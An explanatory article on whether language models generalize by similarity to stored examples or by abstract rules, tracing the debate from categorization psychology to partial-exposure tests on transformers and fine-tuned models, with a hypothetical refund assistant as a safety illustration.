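# Do language models retrieve stored examples or apply abstract rules, and why it matters for safety

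## Exemplars, prototypes and rules

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. When a model receives a request unlike those in its training, it might respond according to how closely the request resembles particular training examples. Or it might apply an abstract rule, a condition that the request either meets or fails, and ignore everything else about the request. Psychologists had debated the same alternatives in people for half a century before anyone studied them in chatbots.

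Psychologists mostly studied how people categorize things by using invented categories. A volunteer sees a card with a shape on it, guesses whether it belongs to group A or group B, and hears whether the guess was right. This repeats until the groups are familiar, and then the volunteer sorts cards they have never seen. Some psychologists think people compare the new cards with individual cards they remember. Others think people compare them with an average or typical member of each group, and a third group thinks people apply a rule they have worked out.

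This debate matters for AI safety because developers can train and test a model on only some of the situations it will face. A model that relies on similarity to its training examples should behave as intended in situations close to them and less predictably in situations farther away. If the model instead applies a rule, it will do so wherever the rule's condition holds, which is desirable only if it learned the rule its developers intended.

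### How a language model learns

The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a long chain of arithmetic on adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has many billions of weights, which are set during training. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that actually followed, and works backward through the network to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error slightly. Training repeats this method, called back-propagation, over trillions of tokens.

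Training has no step that stores the text, and the model would run as before if a developer deleted the training data afterward. Yet models can reproduce some training passages word for word, so the weights do retain traces of particular documents, though nobody can simply look them up.

A model also has its context, which is the text it is currently processing, such as the user's question, the conversation so far and any pasted documents. A model shown five solved puzzles in its prompt will often solve a sixth of the same kind, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, as distinct from in-weights learning. The distinction matters here because the network can compare a new problem directly with examples in its context, whereas training examples remain only through their effect on the weights.

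Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand sample conversations in which an assistant answers politely and refuses dangerous requests. Like the original training, it changes the model's weights. An input is out of distribution when it differs from the training data in a way that matters.

### Strict or partial, abstract or specific

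The psychologists Hahn and Chater (1998) tried to define the loose terms "rule" and "similarity" in *Similarity and rules*. Their example is a creature that is large, brown and furry, barks, and has teeth. Someone might use the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" to conclude that the creature is a dog, without considering its size or color. Someone else might reach the same conclusion by remembering a number of animals and their names, and finding that the most similar one was a dog.

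These procedures differ in two ways. The rule requires a strict match, so the creature either satisfies its condition or does not, while resemblance to a remembered animal is a partial match that comes in degrees. The rule is also more abstract than the creature because it specifies only two features, whereas a remembered dog has as much detail as the new animal.

An exemplar is a particular training instance stored in memory, in whole or in part, that new items can match to varying degrees. A rule is a condition on a few features that an item either meets or fails, whatever its other features. A prototype is a summary of a category, such as the average of its members. An average dog with a definite size, color and coat is as specific as any real dog, so comparing new animals with it is ordinary similarity. But some theorists use "prototype" to mean a list of core features, of which an animal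 must have enough, though not all. This is partial matching to something abstract, and Hahn and Chater leave open whether it counts as similarity. Strict matching without abstraction is a lookup table, which returns the right answer for old items and nothing for new ones.

Whether a stored item serves as a rule or an exemplar depends on how the system uses it, not on the item's form. The fact that monkeys like bananas serves as a rule when someone applies it to a particular monkey, and as an exemplar when someone guesses from it that gorillas like bananas too. A system can also judge similarity using very abstract descriptions, such as the logical forms of sentences, so finding abstract representations in a mind or a network is not enough to show that it uses rules.

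Hahn and Chater add that a system follows a rule only if its knowledge of the rule helps cause its behavior, a requirement that is difficult for anyone who studies neural networks. A motorist who stops at a red light follows a rule in this sense, because knowing the traffic rules is part of why the car stops. Newton's laws only describe the motion of the planets, which move without any knowledge of them. Any regular behavior fits some rule, so we learn how a system works inside only if we know that it follows the rule. The same distinction applies to similarity, since similar rocks make similar splashes in a pond without the pond comparing them.

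Hahn and Chater argue that, by this standard, networks trained by back-propagation neither apply rules nor compute similarity. Such a network keeps no past inputs to match against, and activation flows through the weights. Similar inputs may produce similar outputs, as in the pond example, without the network comparing them. Taken literally, this argument would exclude language models from the debate, but Hahn and Chater were writing about the small networks of the 1990s. The premise that past inputs leave nothing to match looks doubtful for a network that can recite its training text, and it does not apply to examples in the context. Researchers have to examine a large network's internals to find out whether it contains something that works like a stored instance or a represented rule.

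Most experiments on language models observe only inputs and outputs, so they can directly establish only a pattern of generalization. The pattern is exemplar-based if the model treats a new case according to its overall similarity to stored cases, and rule-based if the model treats it according to the few features that suffice to explain the training cases.

### The exemplar account as a formula

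Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, put the exemplar account into numbers, and Robert Nosofsky later extended their model into the generalized context model (GCM), now the standard formal exemplar model. It has three steps. The first measures the distance between a new item x and a stored item y by adding up their differences on each feature, with a weight w for how much attention the feature receives:

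d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

The second turns distance into similarity, which falls off exponentially at a rate c:

s(x, y) = e^(−c · d(x, y))

The third adds up the similarity of x to every stored member of category A and divides by its summed similarity to everything in memory:

P(A | x) = Σ s(x, a) / [Σ s(x, a) + Σ s(x, b)]

Here a runs over the stored members of A and b over those of B. (Statisticians will recognize a kernel method, in which every training case votes with a strength set by its similarity to the new one.)

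Because similarity falls exponentially with distance, adding distances is equivalent to multiplying similarities, as Nosofsky points out in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*. If every feature is either 0 or 1 and gets equal attention, each mismatch multiplies similarity by the same number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.2, two items that differ in one feature have a similarity of 0.2, two differences give 0.04, and three give 0.008.

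So one very similar stored example outweighs several moderately similar ones. An item that differs from one stored example in a single feature and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.208. An item that differs from both in two features has a total of only 0.08, although the total number of differences is the same. Because similarities are multiplied, a single difference can also be nearly enough to rule out a match. Medin and Schaffer give the example of mannequins, which resemble people in many respects but which nobody mistakes for people.

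The attention weights make the model very flexible. A feature with a weight of zero has no effect. If all the attention goes to one feature that separates the categories, the model sorts new items almost exactly as a one-feature rule would, even though it uses only stored examples.

### Nine cards

To tell exemplars from prototypes, an experimenter needs items for which the two accounts make different predictions. Medin and Schaffer built a set of nine such cards in their second experiment, and it became the most heavily used design in the field. The cards showed geometric figures that varied in color, form, size and number. With each feature coded as 1 or 0, the five cards of category A were 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and the four cards of category B were 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. Category A has mostly 1s and category B mostly 0s, but no single feature separates them perfectly.

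Cards 1110 and 1010 differ only in the second feature, where 1110 has the value more typical of A. Any model that compares cards with a typical A card, 1111, and a typical B card, 0000, must therefore rate 1110 as at least as good an example of A as 1010, however it weights the features. Exemplar models instead rate a card mainly by the categories of the individual cards most similar to it. Card 1110 is one feature away from one A card (1010) and two B cards (1100 and 0110), while 1010 is one feature away from two A cards and no B cards.

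With a multiplier of 0.2, card 1110 has a similarity of 1 to its own stored copy, 0.2 to 1010, and 0.04 to each of the other three A cards, for a total of 1.32. Its similarities to the four B cards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.0016 and 0.008, which total about 0.41. P(A) is therefore 1.32 / 1.73, or 0.76. For card 1010, the totals are 1.416 and 0.128, so P(A) is 0.92. A prototype model with the same multiplier compares each card only with the two prototypes. Card 1110 has a similarity of 0.2 to the A prototype and 0.008 to the B prototype, so P(A) is 0.96. Card 1010 is halfway between the prototypes, so its P(A) is 0.50.

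| Card | Exemplar model, P(A) | Prototype model, P(A) | A responses in Nosofsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 (trained) | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 1010 (trained) | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1111 (never shown in training) | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.83 |

People found 1010 easier than 1110. In the original experiment, 32 volunteers went through the nine cards up to 16 times and made an average of 3.3 errors on 1010 and 4.9 on 1110. Only 19 of them completed a run without a mistake. They also did better on 1010 in a later test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

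*Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules* (Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley, 1992) reran the experiment with 40 students, testing all 16 possible cards after each of four blocks of training. The last column of the table comes from this rerun. Card 1010 led from the first block to the last. Students put the typical A card, 1111, in category A less often than the average A card from training, which no pure prototype model allows. The 0.2 in the worked example is only an illustration. It puts 1111 well above 1110, but the students treated the two about alike. With parameters fitted to the data, the exemplar model's squared error over all the test cards was less than a quarter that of a network that amounts to a prototype model.

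In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model*, the prototype theorists Smith and Minda (2000) reanalyzed 30 sets of results from this one design and raised four objections to the exemplar account. First, the categories are small, badly structured and hard to learn, so they may lead people to memorize the cards, and the results may not carry over to other categories. Second, exemplar models fit better only because they reproduce people's advantage on the training cards, and other models fit equally well once they can reproduce it too. Third, a simpler exemplar process than the full model would suffice. Fourth, one important qualitative result that exemplar theory predicts does not appear across the 30 sets as a whole.

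The first objection is especially relevant when the design is applied to machines. The fact that people memorize nine awkward cards is weak evidence about how they learn the category "dog," and weaker evidence about a network that has read trillions of tokens. Still, Jones wrote in 2018, in *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory*, that research on categorization had largely settled on exemplars. Wills, in *Models of Categorization*, explains that the prototype and exemplar accounts are both special cases of a model that stores clusters. One cluster per category gives prototypes, one per item gives exemplars, and a learner might form any number in between. Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms, in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, reanalyzed the same 30 data sets with a model of this kind, which allows a category several prototypes.

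### Why behavior may not settle it

The nine cards distinguish one exemplar model from one family of prototype models. There are respectable arguments that no behavior could distinguish exemplars from abstractions in general, but that question is harder to settle.

One argument against distinguishing rules from similarity is that each can mimic the other. We can turn any rule into a similarity measure by defining two items as similar if the rule gives them the same answer and dissimilar if it does not. A procedure for computing similarity is also itself a kind of rule. Hahn and Chater present this argument and reject it. They reply that the made-up measure is not similarity, because similarity comes in degrees, depends on shared properties in general, and is greatest only when two things are identical. They also argue that a system can compute similarity without containing any statement of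 how to do so, and that even if it did contain one, calling it "rule-based" for that reason would tell us nothing of interest.

The reply does not answer a less artificial case. Suppose a creature is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. This is a strict condition, and so a rule, but it gives exactly the same answers as comparison with a prototype that has all three features, or as a one-layer neural network. Hahn and Chater accept this, but say the three differ in how a system acquires them, how easily it can change them and how they behave under noise. An experimenter therefore needs evidence besides the answers to tell them apart.

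The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1990 that exemplar and abstraction theories are indistinguishable in principle, because a system with an "ideal" abstraction that kept all the information in the exemplars could make every judgment that a system with the exemplars could make. Hahn and Chater answer that a representation that keeps everything is not an abstraction, since leaving details out is what allows a rule to apply to new cases. Their answer is partly about how to define "abstraction", but it helps identify the open question, which is how much detail a system keeps. A test can measure that.

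Another difficulty is that people's answers can reflect an abstraction they never stored in memory. In classic experiments, people learn to classify patterns of random dots, each a distortion of a parent pattern they never see. They later classify the unseen parent better than other new patterns, and after days or weeks they may classify it as well as the training patterns, or better. For years this looked like proof that people store prototypes.

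Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, showed that it was not. His computer model, MINERVA 2, stores only individual experiences, each as a separate trace, even when the same thing happens twice. A trace is a list of features with values of +1, −1 or 0. When a new pattern arrives, the model compares it with all traces and activates each by the cube of its similarity to the pattern. Cubing exaggerates the differences, so similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 become activations of 0.512 and 0.008, a ratio of 64 to 1. The model then adds up the contents of all traces, each weighted by its activation, to produce a sum Hintzman called an echo. Features that the active traces share reinforce each other in the echo and outweigh those peculiar to one trace. Given only a category's name, the model returns something close to the parent pattern. It forms this abstraction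 at the moment of retrieval, and it reproduces the main findings of the dot experiments, including the slower forgetting of the parent.

Nosofsky made the same point with data that others had collected. Volunteers had learned to sort descriptions of people into two clubs. Afterward, they were most confident about which club the typical members belonged to, though they had never seen those descriptions in training, but they best recognized descriptions they had seen often. Some psychologists took this as evidence of two kinds of memory, one for instances and one for abstractions. An exemplar model, which stores only instances, reproduced how the descriptions ranked on both measures with a single adjustable parameter. The rank correlations were 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition. The model based classification on a description's relative similarity to the two clubs' stored examples,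 and recognition on its total similarity to all the stored examples.

The influential 2013 program word2vec learns one list of numbers for each word from all the contexts in which the word occurs. Jones therefore classes it as a prototype model, and notes the drawback that its entry for "bank" blends the riverside and financial senses. A model like Hintzman's stores the contexts separately and blends them only when it encounters the word. Current language models fit neither description neatly, because they start with one entry per token but compute a new representation of each word from the surrounding text.

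Rules and similarity may also be a single mechanism. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to play a game with numbers under 100. A hidden concept covers some of the numbers. The player sees one or more numbers that it covers and rates how likely it is to cover various others. Given only 16, people spread their ratings over many numbers, rating 8 slightly higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two as nearly certain and all other numbers near zero. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, they rated numbers by how close they were to those shown, and the ratings fell below 0.5 at two or three steps beyond the numbers shown.

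One calculation yields all three patterns. The learner in Tenenbaum's model considers about 5,000 candidate concepts, such as "even numbers," "powers of two" and "numbers from 16 to 23." If a concept contains k numbers and the examples are random draws from it, the chance of drawing any particular n examples is (1/k)ⁿ. Each new example therefore multiplies the advantage of small concepts that fit the examples over large ones that also fit. To rate a new number, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the fitting concepts that contain it.

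Prior plausibility aside, a single example favors powers of two over even numbers by a factor of about 8, because there are 50 even numbers up to 100 and only six powers of two (not counting 1). Four examples favor powers of two by a factor of about 4,800. That concept then has nearly all the weight, and the learner seems to follow a rule. For 16, 23, 19 and 20, the candidates are ranges such as 16 to 23 and 15 to 24, which have eight and ten members. Four examples favor the smaller range by a factor of only 2.4, so dozens of overlapping ranges still carry weight and the ratings fall off gradually.

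The full calculation accounted for 91 percent of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the preference for small concepts accounted for 74 percent, and one that used only the single best concept accounted for 47 percent. Tenenbaum concludes that rules and similarity are two ends of a continuum, though the brain might still use separate mechanisms to approximate each end. Eight people playing a number game are a weak basis for a theory of the mind, but one working example is enough to show that a single learner can look rule-based on one set of examples and similarity-based on another. A claim about how people or models generalize is likely to be wrong if it doesn't mention the examples they saw.

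A similar thought led Ben Ambridge, who studies how children learn language, to revise his exemplar account after it drew extensive criticism. In his reply, *Abstractions made of exemplars*, Ambridge (2020) granted that the choice between exemplars and abstractions was "something of a false dichotomy." He now proposed that speakers store all the utterances they hear, subject to forgetting and inattention, and re-represent them at several levels of abstraction when they use language. He gave the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-3 as working illustrations. In his view, textbook categories such as "determiner" are only human-readable approximations to what people and many-layered networks form. This position is attractive, but it uses the networks as evidence for a view about storage that nobody had established for the networks, which need explaining as much as the children do.

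### Two predictions for situations outside training

Pure versions of the two accounts still make different predictions about cases that training did not cover, and those are the cases that matter for safety.

If a system generalizes from exemplars, its behavior should be graded and local, shifting as a new case shares more or fewer features with stored ones, including features irrelevant to the right answer. A wrongly stored example should also mostly affect cases similar to it. If a learner in the nine-card example mistakenly stores card 1011 under B, P(A) for that card falls from 0.95 to 0.23 in the exemplar model with the 0.2 multiplier. It falls from 0.92 to 0.79 for the neighboring card 1010, and only from 0.30 to 0.29 for 0110, which is three features away.

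A rule should apply uniformly wherever its condition holds, even in cases that are otherwise unusual, so damage to the rule causes errors wherever it applies. For example, someone who has learned "not red, or a triangle" and misremembers it as "red, or not a triangle" will make mistakes across the whole range of cards. Hahn and Chater proposed this contrast between local and global errors as a test, and in 1998 they knew of nobody who had tried it.

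Extrapolation offers another test. Suppose people learn to press a button longer for larger figures on a screen, and then see a figure larger than any before. They press longer than they did for the largest earlier figure, whereas copying the nearest remembered case would produce a press of the same length. Hahn and Chater count this as strong evidence against stored instances, but not as evidence for a rule, because a one-layer network with no rule in it does the same. Wills describes a similar test in categorization. If people draw a boundary between two categories, they should classify a new item far from both the boundary and every known example at least as accurately as one close to the familiar examples. Some experiments find extrapolation that is hard to explain without such a boundary.

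Rules and remembered examples often both influence a judgment. Old cases that look similar still sway people who know an explicit rule. So a useful test uses cases where the rule and the similar examples give different answers, for instance by withholding one combination of features from training and testing it afterward, and measures how often the answers follow each.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model assistant on records in which every refund request above $100 went to a human supervisor, and all of those requests came by email and concerned electronics. Then someone asks in a chat window for a $5,000 refund on a plane ticket. An assistant that goes by overall resemblance may well handle the request itself, because it looks little like the cases that went to a supervisor. An assistant that learned the rule "above $100" will pass it on, as it will every large request in any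 form. But the rule "concerns electronics" fits the same records just as well, and an assistant that learned that rule will approve every large refund on anything else without consulting a supervisor.

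## The partial-exposure test

In the refund records, large amounts and electronics always went together, so the records didn't show which of the two sends a request to a supervisor. Suppose the company now adds records of small refunds, some on electronics and some on plane tickets, all of which the assistant handled alone. Of the two features, only the amount now fits every record. The records still contain no large refund on a plane ticket, so a request for one is a useful test. An assistant that learned the rule "above $100" will send it to a supervisor. An assistant that goes by resemblance could send it to a supervisor or handle it alone, because the request is equally similar to the large electronics refunds and the small plane-ticket refunds.

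*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) presents a test for machine learning systems built around this kind of gap. In its example, green objects are called "dax" and purple objects are called "fep," whatever their shape. A learner trains on one of three sets of examples and then has to name a green circle, which none of the sets contains.

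In the cue-conflict set, every dax is a green diamond and every fep is a purple circle. Color and shape predict the name equally well, so a learner naming a green circle must choose between them. A learner could make either choice using rules or stored examples, so the answer shows only which feature the learner picks up more readily. People usually go by shape and say "fep."

The zero-shot set contains green diamonds and purple diamonds but no circles. Both accounts predict "dax" for the green circle, because color is the only feature that separates the names, and the circle shares its color with the green diamonds and nothing with the purple ones. As a baseline, this set shows whether the learner has learned color and can handle an unfamiliar shape.

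The partial-exposure set adds purple circles, labeled "fep," to the zero-shot set. The learner has now seen circles, but never a green one. Since feps come in both shapes, shape cannot be the rule, and a rule-based learner still labels the green circle "dax." But the green circle now matches the purple circles in shape as well as the green diamonds in color, so an exemplar-based learner has no basis for preferring either name.

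Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures from the accuracy on the withheld combination:

feature-level bias = cue-conflict accuracy − 0.5

exemplar bias = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

Feature-level bias ranges from −0.5, for a learner that always follows the irrelevant feature, to 0.5, for one that always follows the feature that determines the label. Exemplar bias is zero for a learner that follows the rule, because the purple circles don't change its answer. All three conditions have the same total number of training items and the same balance between labels.

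### Working the example

Each item is written as two letters, the first for color (A is purple, B is green) and the second for shape (X is a circle, W is a diamond). In partial exposure, AX and AW have one label and BW has the other. The test item is BX, and a rule based on color gives it BW's label with certainty.

The generalized context model (GCM) adds up similarities instead. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, BX has a similarity of 0.2 to AX, 0.04 to AW and 0.2 to BW. If each training item appears equally often, the chance that BX gets BW's label is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.2), or 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.83 for the zero-shot set, so this learner has an exemplar bias of 0.38.

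The result is very different if the learner ignores shape. A mismatch in shape then doesn't reduce similarity, so BX has a similarity of 1 to BW. If a mismatch in color reduces similarity to 0.01, the chance of BW's label is 1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.98. The exemplar bias falls to about 0.01, almost the same as for a rule. The table gives the chance that each learner assigns BW's label to BX.

| Training set | Items with one label | Items with the other label | Exemplars, equal attention | Exemplars, attention on color only |
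|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | AX | BW | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Zero shot | AW | BW | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Partial exposure | AX, AW | BW | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Ignoring shape is not enough by itself. If color mismatches still left a similarity of 0.2, the last figure would be 0.71. But the GCM's attention weights add up to one, so attention taken from shape goes to color, and color mismatches then lower similarity more. Animals seem to shift their attention in a similar way. *Selective attention in rat visual category learning* fitted the GCM to rats' choices and found that rats trained on a one-feature category moved their attention to that feature, as the best strategy requires.

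A good score on partial exposure therefore cannot rule out the use of stored examples. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017) describes experiments in which volunteers received a rule that always worked, saw 12 examples of it, and then classified new items with only 5 to 9 percent errors. Yet they were faster to accept items that resembled the examples in features irrelevant to the rule. The partial-exposure test can show whether an irrelevant feature still changes the answers.

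The number of copies of each example also affects the prediction. To balance the labels, Dasgupta and colleagues present BW as often as AX and AW together. In the GCM with equal attention, this doubles BW's contribution and raises the probability that the test item gets BW's label from 0.45 to 0.625. A pure exemplar learner's responses will therefore not necessarily be near an even split.

### Film reviews and faces

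Dasgupta and colleagues first tried their measures on simple learners that classified points in a plane. Logistic regression, which separates the labels with a straight line, had no exemplar bias. A Gaussian process, which judges each new point by its similarity to the training points, had a large bias, which grew when similarity fell off faster with distance. Small neural networks fell in between.

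They then trained a small recurrent network, an older design for processing text, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was the word "film," which appears in about half the reviews and equally often in positive and negative ones. After zero-shot training, in which the network never saw the word, it classified 84 percent of the withheld reviews correctly. After partial exposure, it classified 30.1 percent correctly, which gives an exemplar bias of 0.54.

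An accuracy of 30.1 percent is well below chance, and an exemplar learner that weighted both features equally would do better. In the cue-conflict condition, where both features were available, the network got only 19.7 percent right, so it learned the word "film" much more easily than sentiment. The drop from 84 percent therefore reflects a strong preference for the wrong feature as well as a failure to discard it. The network made some use of the additional reviews, since it did about 10 points better than in cue conflict.

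The experiment on photographs of faces separates the two biases better. Dasgupta and colleagues trained image networks of various sizes on six pairs of attributes, such as having high cheekbones or wearing lipstick. Exemplar bias varied with feature-level bias but not with network size, and it remained above zero even for pairs whose features were equally easy to learn.

Blond men are rare in this dataset, so a network trained on it is in something like the partial-exposure condition. A network trained to recognize men correctly identified 60 percent of blond men when its training data included blond women. When Dasgupta and colleagues discarded the blond women, so that the training data contained no blond people, it identified 75 percent. A network trained to recognize blond hair got 50 percent of blond men right when its training data included men with other hair colors, and 68 percent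 without them. The discarded photographs were correctly labeled and consistent with the right rule, but they tied blond hair to women, and men to darker hair. Similarly, in the refund example, adding correct records of small plane-ticket refunds could make the assistant more likely to approve large ones.

The drop in accuracy after partial exposure is not explained by the strength of the spurious correlation in the training data. Partial exposure creates this correlation because the irrelevant feature happens to predict the label, and in the standard partial-exposure set it is 0.58. Dasgupta and colleagues built other training sets with the same correlation but a different mix of combinations, and accuracy on the test combination stayed close to the zero-shot level.

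With balanced labels, however, any other training set with the same correlation must include some examples of the withheld combination. In the control set for faces, a quarter of the items with the test label had that combination. An exemplar learner should do better when it has seen such examples. The control therefore shows that the missing combination matters more than the correlation, but it doesn't show how the network uses what it has seen.

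Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, explain how a network might extract the right rule and still be affected by memorized combinations. Their theory covers kernel models, which score a new item by adding up its similarities to the training items, each multiplied by a fitted weight. These models approximate neural networks under certain conditions. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that if similarity depends only on how many features two items share, an item's score is the sum of a value for each of its features and a value for each combination of them that appeared in training. BX, a new combination of two features, has no combination value, so its score is the value of B plus the value of X.

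Suppose training fits scores of −1 to AX and AW and +1 to BW, using the smallest weights that work, and that items with nothing in common have zero similarity. If the model represents only single features, BX scores +1, as the rule requires. If a fifth of an item's similarity to itself comes from its particular combination of features, BX scores 0.47. If half does, BX scores 0.14. The score is still positive, so the answer is correct, but the model has partly memorized the combinations instead of learning about the features, and a slight preference for shape could now reverse the answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak, and they found that the theory captured the behavior of several kinds of deep image network.

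### From weights and from context

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the partial-exposure test to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial items. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each feature, and neither feature was easier to learn than the other.

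In the test of learning in weights, a transformer trained on AX, AW and BW with fixed labels always gave BX the same label as BW, as the rule requires. The test of learning in context used a transformer that had first learned to look up labels in its input. Each practice sequence contained 12 labeled examples of three kinds, with newly assigned labels, followed by another item of one of those kinds. Rules and exemplars solve this task equally well, so the practice favored neither. When the context then contained AX, AW and BW, the transformer gave BX the two relevant labels equally often. The context also contained a third label, so the even split was not random guessing.

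Chan and colleagues call this behavior exemplar-based, but it does not quite match the GCM. They usually showed BW twice as often as the other items, and the worked example predicts 0.625 for that case. Without the repetition, it predicts 0.45. They found an even split in both cases, which looks more like a comparison with the closest kinds of example than a sum over every copy.

Chan and colleagues also tested pretrained language models in context, using words for colors and shapes as the features and nonsense words as the labels. In cue conflict, a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) chose labels by color more often than by shape. The researchers therefore measured how much more often it followed the predictive feature in partial exposure than in cue conflict. The rate was higher in partial exposure for both color and shape, so the model's in-context learning was partly rule-based.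 A 7-billion-parameter model was less rule-based, and a 1-billion-parameter model behaved almost exactly like an exemplar learner.

Small rises on this measure are hard to interpret because a model that uses no rule can also produce them. With balanced labels, the GCM in the worked example rises from 0.50 in cue conflict to 0.625 in partial exposure, because half of the examples with the competing label no longer share a feature with the test item.

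Chan and colleagues suggested that language has a rule-like structure that large models learn to exploit. In support, they trained a small transformer on sequences that could be solved only by applying a rule to the context, and it then generalized by rule. Making the small transformers larger did not have this effect. Chan and colleagues did not test what the language models had learned in their weights, since that would have required retraining them on controlled data. So the contrast between rule-like generalization from weights and exemplar-like generalization from context comes from small networks trained on artificial data. This contrast also fits poorly with the earlier film-review and face results, which came from learning in weights too. The studies differed in their networks, their data and how easy each feature was to learn, and neither paper shows which of these explains the different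 results.

### Copying or combining in newer models

Later work with cue conflict shows how easily a model's preferred feature changes. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, tested versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o. The researchers might call a green cube a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep," and then ask about a yellow cube. The models leaned toward shape overall, and in this task more strongly with photographs than with written descriptions. In text, mentioning color before shape made them rely less on shape. The color preference that Chan and colleagues found may have a similar source, since English usually puts the color first, as in "red cube." A partial-exposure score for a language model therefore needs a cue-conflict baseline with exactly the same wording.

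In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models a test much like the partial-exposure test. Each prompt defines word endings for four meanings, such as "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The model then sees three of the four combinations of size and number on made-up words, such as "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and has to produce the fourth, the word for many big wugs. A model that combines the definitions answers "wug-or-nak," while one that copies the closest example answers "wug-or-um." The endings change from prompt to prompt, so a model cannot rely on ones it learned in training.

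Six models strongly favored the copied answer, eight strongly favored the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not determine which group a model was in. Pythia-12B, an older open model with 12 billion parameters, copied the answer, while Qwen3-1.7B, a newer one with 1.7 billion, combined the definitions. Chan and colleagues may have been right that larger models are more rule-based when other things are equal, but differences in training can evidently outweigh size.

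This test is easier than partial exposure in one respect, because the prompt states the rule and the model only has to use it. It is also more informative, because Yang and colleagues blocked the model's access to selected words in the prompt to see which ones controlled the answer. In the Pythia models that copied, blocking the ending in the closest example changed the scores about twice as much as blocking the word "many" in the question. In the models that combined the definitions, blocking "many" had several times the effect of blocking the ending.

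They also followed models through pretraining, the original training on a large body of text. In OLMo-2-7B, the model they sampled most closely, the question word began to influence answers more than the closest example did somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model's accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write the missing form without a list of options only at about 3.6 trillion. The model therefore gave wrong answers for a long stretch after the question word had become the stronger influence.

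Further training could produce the change quickly. Yang and colleagues continued pretraining SmolLM2-1.7B, a copying model, with 3 percent of its text replaced by synthetic documents that defined endings and then asked about them. Within 50 million tokens, the share of probability on the copied answer fell from 82 percent to nearly zero. In a smaller model, documents that showed every requested combination worked as well as documents that withheld some, so the model did not need practice with missing combinations. Suppressing the parts of that smaller model that favored copying was not enough to produce the right answer. The new skill was also narrow, as similar training gave five larger models no general improvement on other tasks that require combining familiar parts.

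### Fine-tuning compared with the prompt

For factual knowledge, the contrast between weights and context looks almost like the reverse of the one in the small transformers. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents (or a large sample of them) in its prompt, then asked it questions that required an inference.

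One dataset described fictional celebrities. The training data always gave the name before the description for the celebrities used in the test, but gave both orders for others. When given a description and asked for the name, the fine-tuned model was almost never right. It always chose names that had appeared as answers in training. With the documents in its prompt, the model was right nearly every time.

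The difference was smaller in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories modeled on real animals and objects, but replaced the real words with nonsense ones so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge. After fine-tuning on articles about the hierarchy, the model did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusion. Putting the articles in the prompt still gave better results on reversals and on syllogisms, such as concluding that dogs are warm-blooded because dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. Both methods did poorly when the training data mentioned only a category's parent and the model had to infer the rest.

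Chan and colleagues tested which features a network uses to choose a label it has practiced many times. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can use a fact in a form it has not practiced. A network might pass the first test and fail the second, so it isn't safe to generalize that "weights give rules" or that "context gives rules." In a preliminary test closer to partial exposure, Lampinen and colleagues also used an invented mathematical procedure and withheld some combinations of its steps. Learning from the prompt generally worked better there too, especially with few examples. All of their experiments used a single model.

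They also narrowed the gap by having a language model read the training documents in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often did better than the model with the documents in its prompt. The new sentences followed from the originals, but fine-tuning on the originals alone had not enabled the model to use those consequences when it answered questions.

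### Finding a rule from examples

In the partial-exposure test, the learner has only one simple rule to find. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses 112 rules from an earlier experiment on people. The learner sees small sets of objects that vary in size, color and shape, works out which ones an invented adjective describes, and receives the correct labels after each set. For 34 of the rules, the answer depends only on an object's own features, as in "circle or blue." For the other 78, it can depend on the rest of the set, as in "same color as another object."

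By the last quarter of about 75 objects, GPT-4 classified 98.7 percent correctly on the feature rules, compared with 93.2 percent for people. On the 78 harder rules, people got 79.2 percent, Gemma-7B, a much smaller open model, got 78.4 percent, and GPT-4 got 73.7 percent. These older models already matched people at learning many rules from examples in a prompt.

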